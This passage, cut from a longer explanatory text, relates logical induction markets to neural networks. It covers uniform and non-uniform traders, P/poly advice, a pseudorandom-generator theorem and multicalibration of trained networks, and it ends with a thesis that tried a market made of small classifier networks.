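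Conversely, neural networks can calculate whatever trades a polynomial-time program can. For any such program, another fast program can write an equivalent sequence of circuits, one for each input length, and a network can reproduce each circuit gate by gate. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x", and the single node max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". These two operations are enough to build any circuit.

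Complexity theorists call such a sequence of circuits *uniform*. In the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, the program that writes the circuits receives n in unary, as a trader's program does.

Networks of polynomial size also have the closure properties that made polynomial time convenient, because joining two networks gives one about as large as both together, which is still polynomial. Under a fixed limit of a billion parameters, joining two networks of the maximum size would produce one that is too large.

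### New weights every day

If instead each day can have its own network with any weights, and no program has to produce them, each network can contain the answer to that day's question. For example, to bet correctly on the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n), the network for day n only has to output one stored digit, even though no program could calculate that digit in time.

Any computable market can be exploited by some trader in this class. The earlier trader with no time limit had to run the market's program before it could bet on sentences about the market's own prices. A network with arbitrary weights doesn't need to, because its weights for each day can already encode "buy" or "sell". Some sequence of weights encodes the right instruction for every day, and the trader with those weights makes the same winning bets as the earlier trader.

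Even prices that no program can compute don't help if the deductive process leaves some infinite string of bits completely open. The argument builds a string that turns out to be very cheap to bet on:

1. On day n, take the string chosen so far and consider at least n² ways of extending it, but only a small multiple of n². At most one of them can be right.
2. If their prices add up to more than 2 dollars on infinitely many days, a trader that sells one share of each on those days gains more than 1 dollar every time, without risk.
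3. Otherwise, from some day on, the cheapest extension costs at most 2/n² dollars. A trader buys one share of it and adds those bits to the string.

The second trader spends less than 4 dollars in total. In a world where the whole string is right, each of its shares pays 1 dollar, so after 1,000 purchases it is at least 996 dollars ahead. That world is always plausible, so one of the two traders exploits the market. Both traders write short orders and need weights chosen with knowledge of the market's future prices.

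LIA could not list these traders. With only two networks to choose from each day, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, different traders over the first 100 days. Over infinitely many days, there are more than even an infinite list can contain.

It therefore matters in which sense a model of machine learning is non-uniform. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes trained networks using the class *P/poly*, which contains everything that polynomial-size circuits can compute, whether or not a program can produce those circuits. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports that two-layer transformers can express everything in this class if they write out polynomially many steps.

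Fortnow treats a network's weights as the extra information, or *advice*, that such circuits contain. He says the latest models have about a trillion weights and take up to about a million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) as input. The number of weights is therefore roughly the square of the input length, which makes the weights comparable to advice of polynomial size.

Advice is far less powerful in this setting than in the market. A model can't store an answer for every possible million-token text, because there are vastly more such texts than weights. A trader's program needs only one stored answer for each day, because its only possible input on day n is the number n.

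### What training can find

Fortnow notes that the process of training a neural network is typically uniform, meaning that one training program works for models of different sizes. So having weights that nobody wrote by hand doesn't put a trained network in the class with arbitrary weights. If a trader trains a network on the sentences revealed so far and the training takes polynomial time, the whole procedure is a polynomial-time trader and cannot exploit any logical inductor.

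Training has to count towards the time limit. Fortnow contrasts training runs that last months with answers that take seconds or minutes. If training took n⁵ steps and running the network took n, then under a limit of n² steps the trader could run the network but not train it. If the limit could be any polynomial, the trader could do both.

A market that only has to withstand trained networks may have much weaker guarantees. If a suitable network exists but training never finds it, no trader corrects the prices. Fortnow gives an example from cryptography, in which a function f scrambles messages and is easy to compute and reverse with a secret key but not without it. Each training example is f(x) followed by the original message x. A network with the key in its weights could predict every bit of x from f(x), but any efficient training method that could find such a network would break the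 cipher.

Suppose a market priced each of these bits at 50 cents. A network with the key could double its money on every bet, but efficient training would not produce such a network. If the key has a fixed length, a logical inductor can't keep these prices forever, because some polynomial-time trader has the key written into its program. LIA would reach that trader by going through a list of programs, which amounts to trying all possible keys. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys.

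Even the best efficient predictor can do no better than guess on some sequences. Fortnow's main theorem concerns a *pseudorandom generator*, which turns a short random key into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If the key has 128 bits and the string has 1,000, only 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible strings can appear. The theorem is that if a polynomial-size circuit can compute a probability distribution μ that fits the generator's strings at least as well as uniform guessing does, and μ doesn't give any string an extremely small probability, then μ must be almost uniform.

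The proof uses the quantity log₂(1/μ(x)) − n for a string x of n bits, which measures how much worse μ predicts x than uniform guessing does. Its average over the generator's strings is at most zero, since μ fits them at least as well as uniform guessing does. Its average over truly random strings is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from uniform guessing, which is never negative. If the two averages differed noticeably, one could use the quantity to tell the generator's strings from random ones. Both averages must therefore be close to zero.

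Logical inductors price a $1 bet on the value of an unpredictable decimal digit at 10 cents for a similar reason. Both results describe good probabilities but don't show how to find them.

### Networks that set the prices

A trained network can also take the place of the market. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that networks trained well enough are usually multicalibrated against smaller networks. Their tests are easy to read as trades. A test c receives the background information x and the forecast f(x), and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the outcome is y, the test's score is

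c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x)).

This is the profit from buying c shares at a price of f(x), where a negative c means a sale. A predictor is multicalibrated to within γ if every test in the class has an average score between −γ and γ. With γ = 0.01, a trader in the class whose orders never exceed one share can gain at most 1 cent per round on average.

The theorem considers networks with n nodes whose mean squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for that size. For any k and α, it says that such a network is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε) against all tests with k nodes, except for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. The proof has four steps:

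1. If a test has an average score of β, adding β × c to the forecast and cutting the result off at 0 and 1 lowers the mean squared error by at least β².
2. The corrected forecast needs n + k + 2 nodes: n for the old network, k for the test and 2 for the cut-off.
3. The lowest possible error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. It can therefore drop by more than α over k + 2 extra nodes for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.
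4. For every other n, the correction can lower the error by at most α + ε, so β² is at most α + ε.

The earlier forecaster illustrates the first step. It always gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, although rain falls on 45 per cent of winter days. Half the days are in winter, so a test that outputs 1 in winter and 0 in summer has an average score of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The correction raises the winter forecast to 37.5 per cent, which lowers the mean squared error by about 0.0084, more than the guaranteed 0.0056.

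For tests with 1,000 nodes and an average score of at most 0.01, α is 0.0001 when training is perfect. There are then at most about 10 million exceptional sizes, so a size picked at random from the first billion would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of being exceptional. Adding a small per-node penalty to the error avoids the exceptions, and a predictor with about 10 million nodes is then enough. The predictor may still have to be 10,000 times as large as the tests.

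Błasiok and colleagues could not determine whether neural networks have that many exceptional sizes. They proved that a simpler family does, up to a constant factor. In that family, a function's size is the number of input bits it depends on. If the outcome is the majority of m bits and the predictor uses only m − k of them, a test can score well by taking the majority of the k bits left out.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches a low enough error. As of 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured the multicalibration of large networks trained on massive data sets, although several had found large networks to be well calibrated overall. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies related tests for language models, which are limited in size and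 are used to distinguish the real next k tokens of a document from k tokens generated by the model.

The guarantee also differs in kind from the logical induction criterion. A trader that gains 1 cent a round passes the test above with γ = 0.01, but over endless rounds its profit is unlimited, which the criterion rules out. The averages assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. But mathematical sentences arrive in a particular order, and a forecaster that does well on the short ones may do badly on later, harder ones.

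### An attempt at a market of networks

These works contain very little evidence about how a market of learned traders would perform. *Parafinitary Learning* (Pozorski, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, adapts the definitions of logical induction to small networks that classify points in a plane. It writes each of a point's two coordinates as 32 bits and treats the point as a sentence. The price is the probability that the point belongs to class 1.

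The design works in rounds:

1. The networks each give an output for every point on the market, and a formula turns the average output into a price.
2. The market reveals the classes of some of the points and fixes their prices at random values on the correct side of 50 cents.
3. The networks train on the new prices instead of on the labels 0 and 1.

The purpose was to stop the networks' outputs from growing without limit as their probabilities approached 0 or 1. Pozorski reports, without figures, that accuracy stayed about the same and that fewer networks gave the same answer for every point. The market reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

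The accuracy figures in the thesis come from networks that were combined without the market. The best combination classified 89.7 per cent of the test points correctly, averaged over three artificial data sets with 500 test points each. A standard method, the Gaussian process classifier, reached 93.9 per cent.

Pozorski acknowledges that the design isn't yet a proper market, because the networks don't buy or sell shares, make profits or have budgets. A network that has been wrong in every round therefore has as much influence on the next price as one that has always been right.
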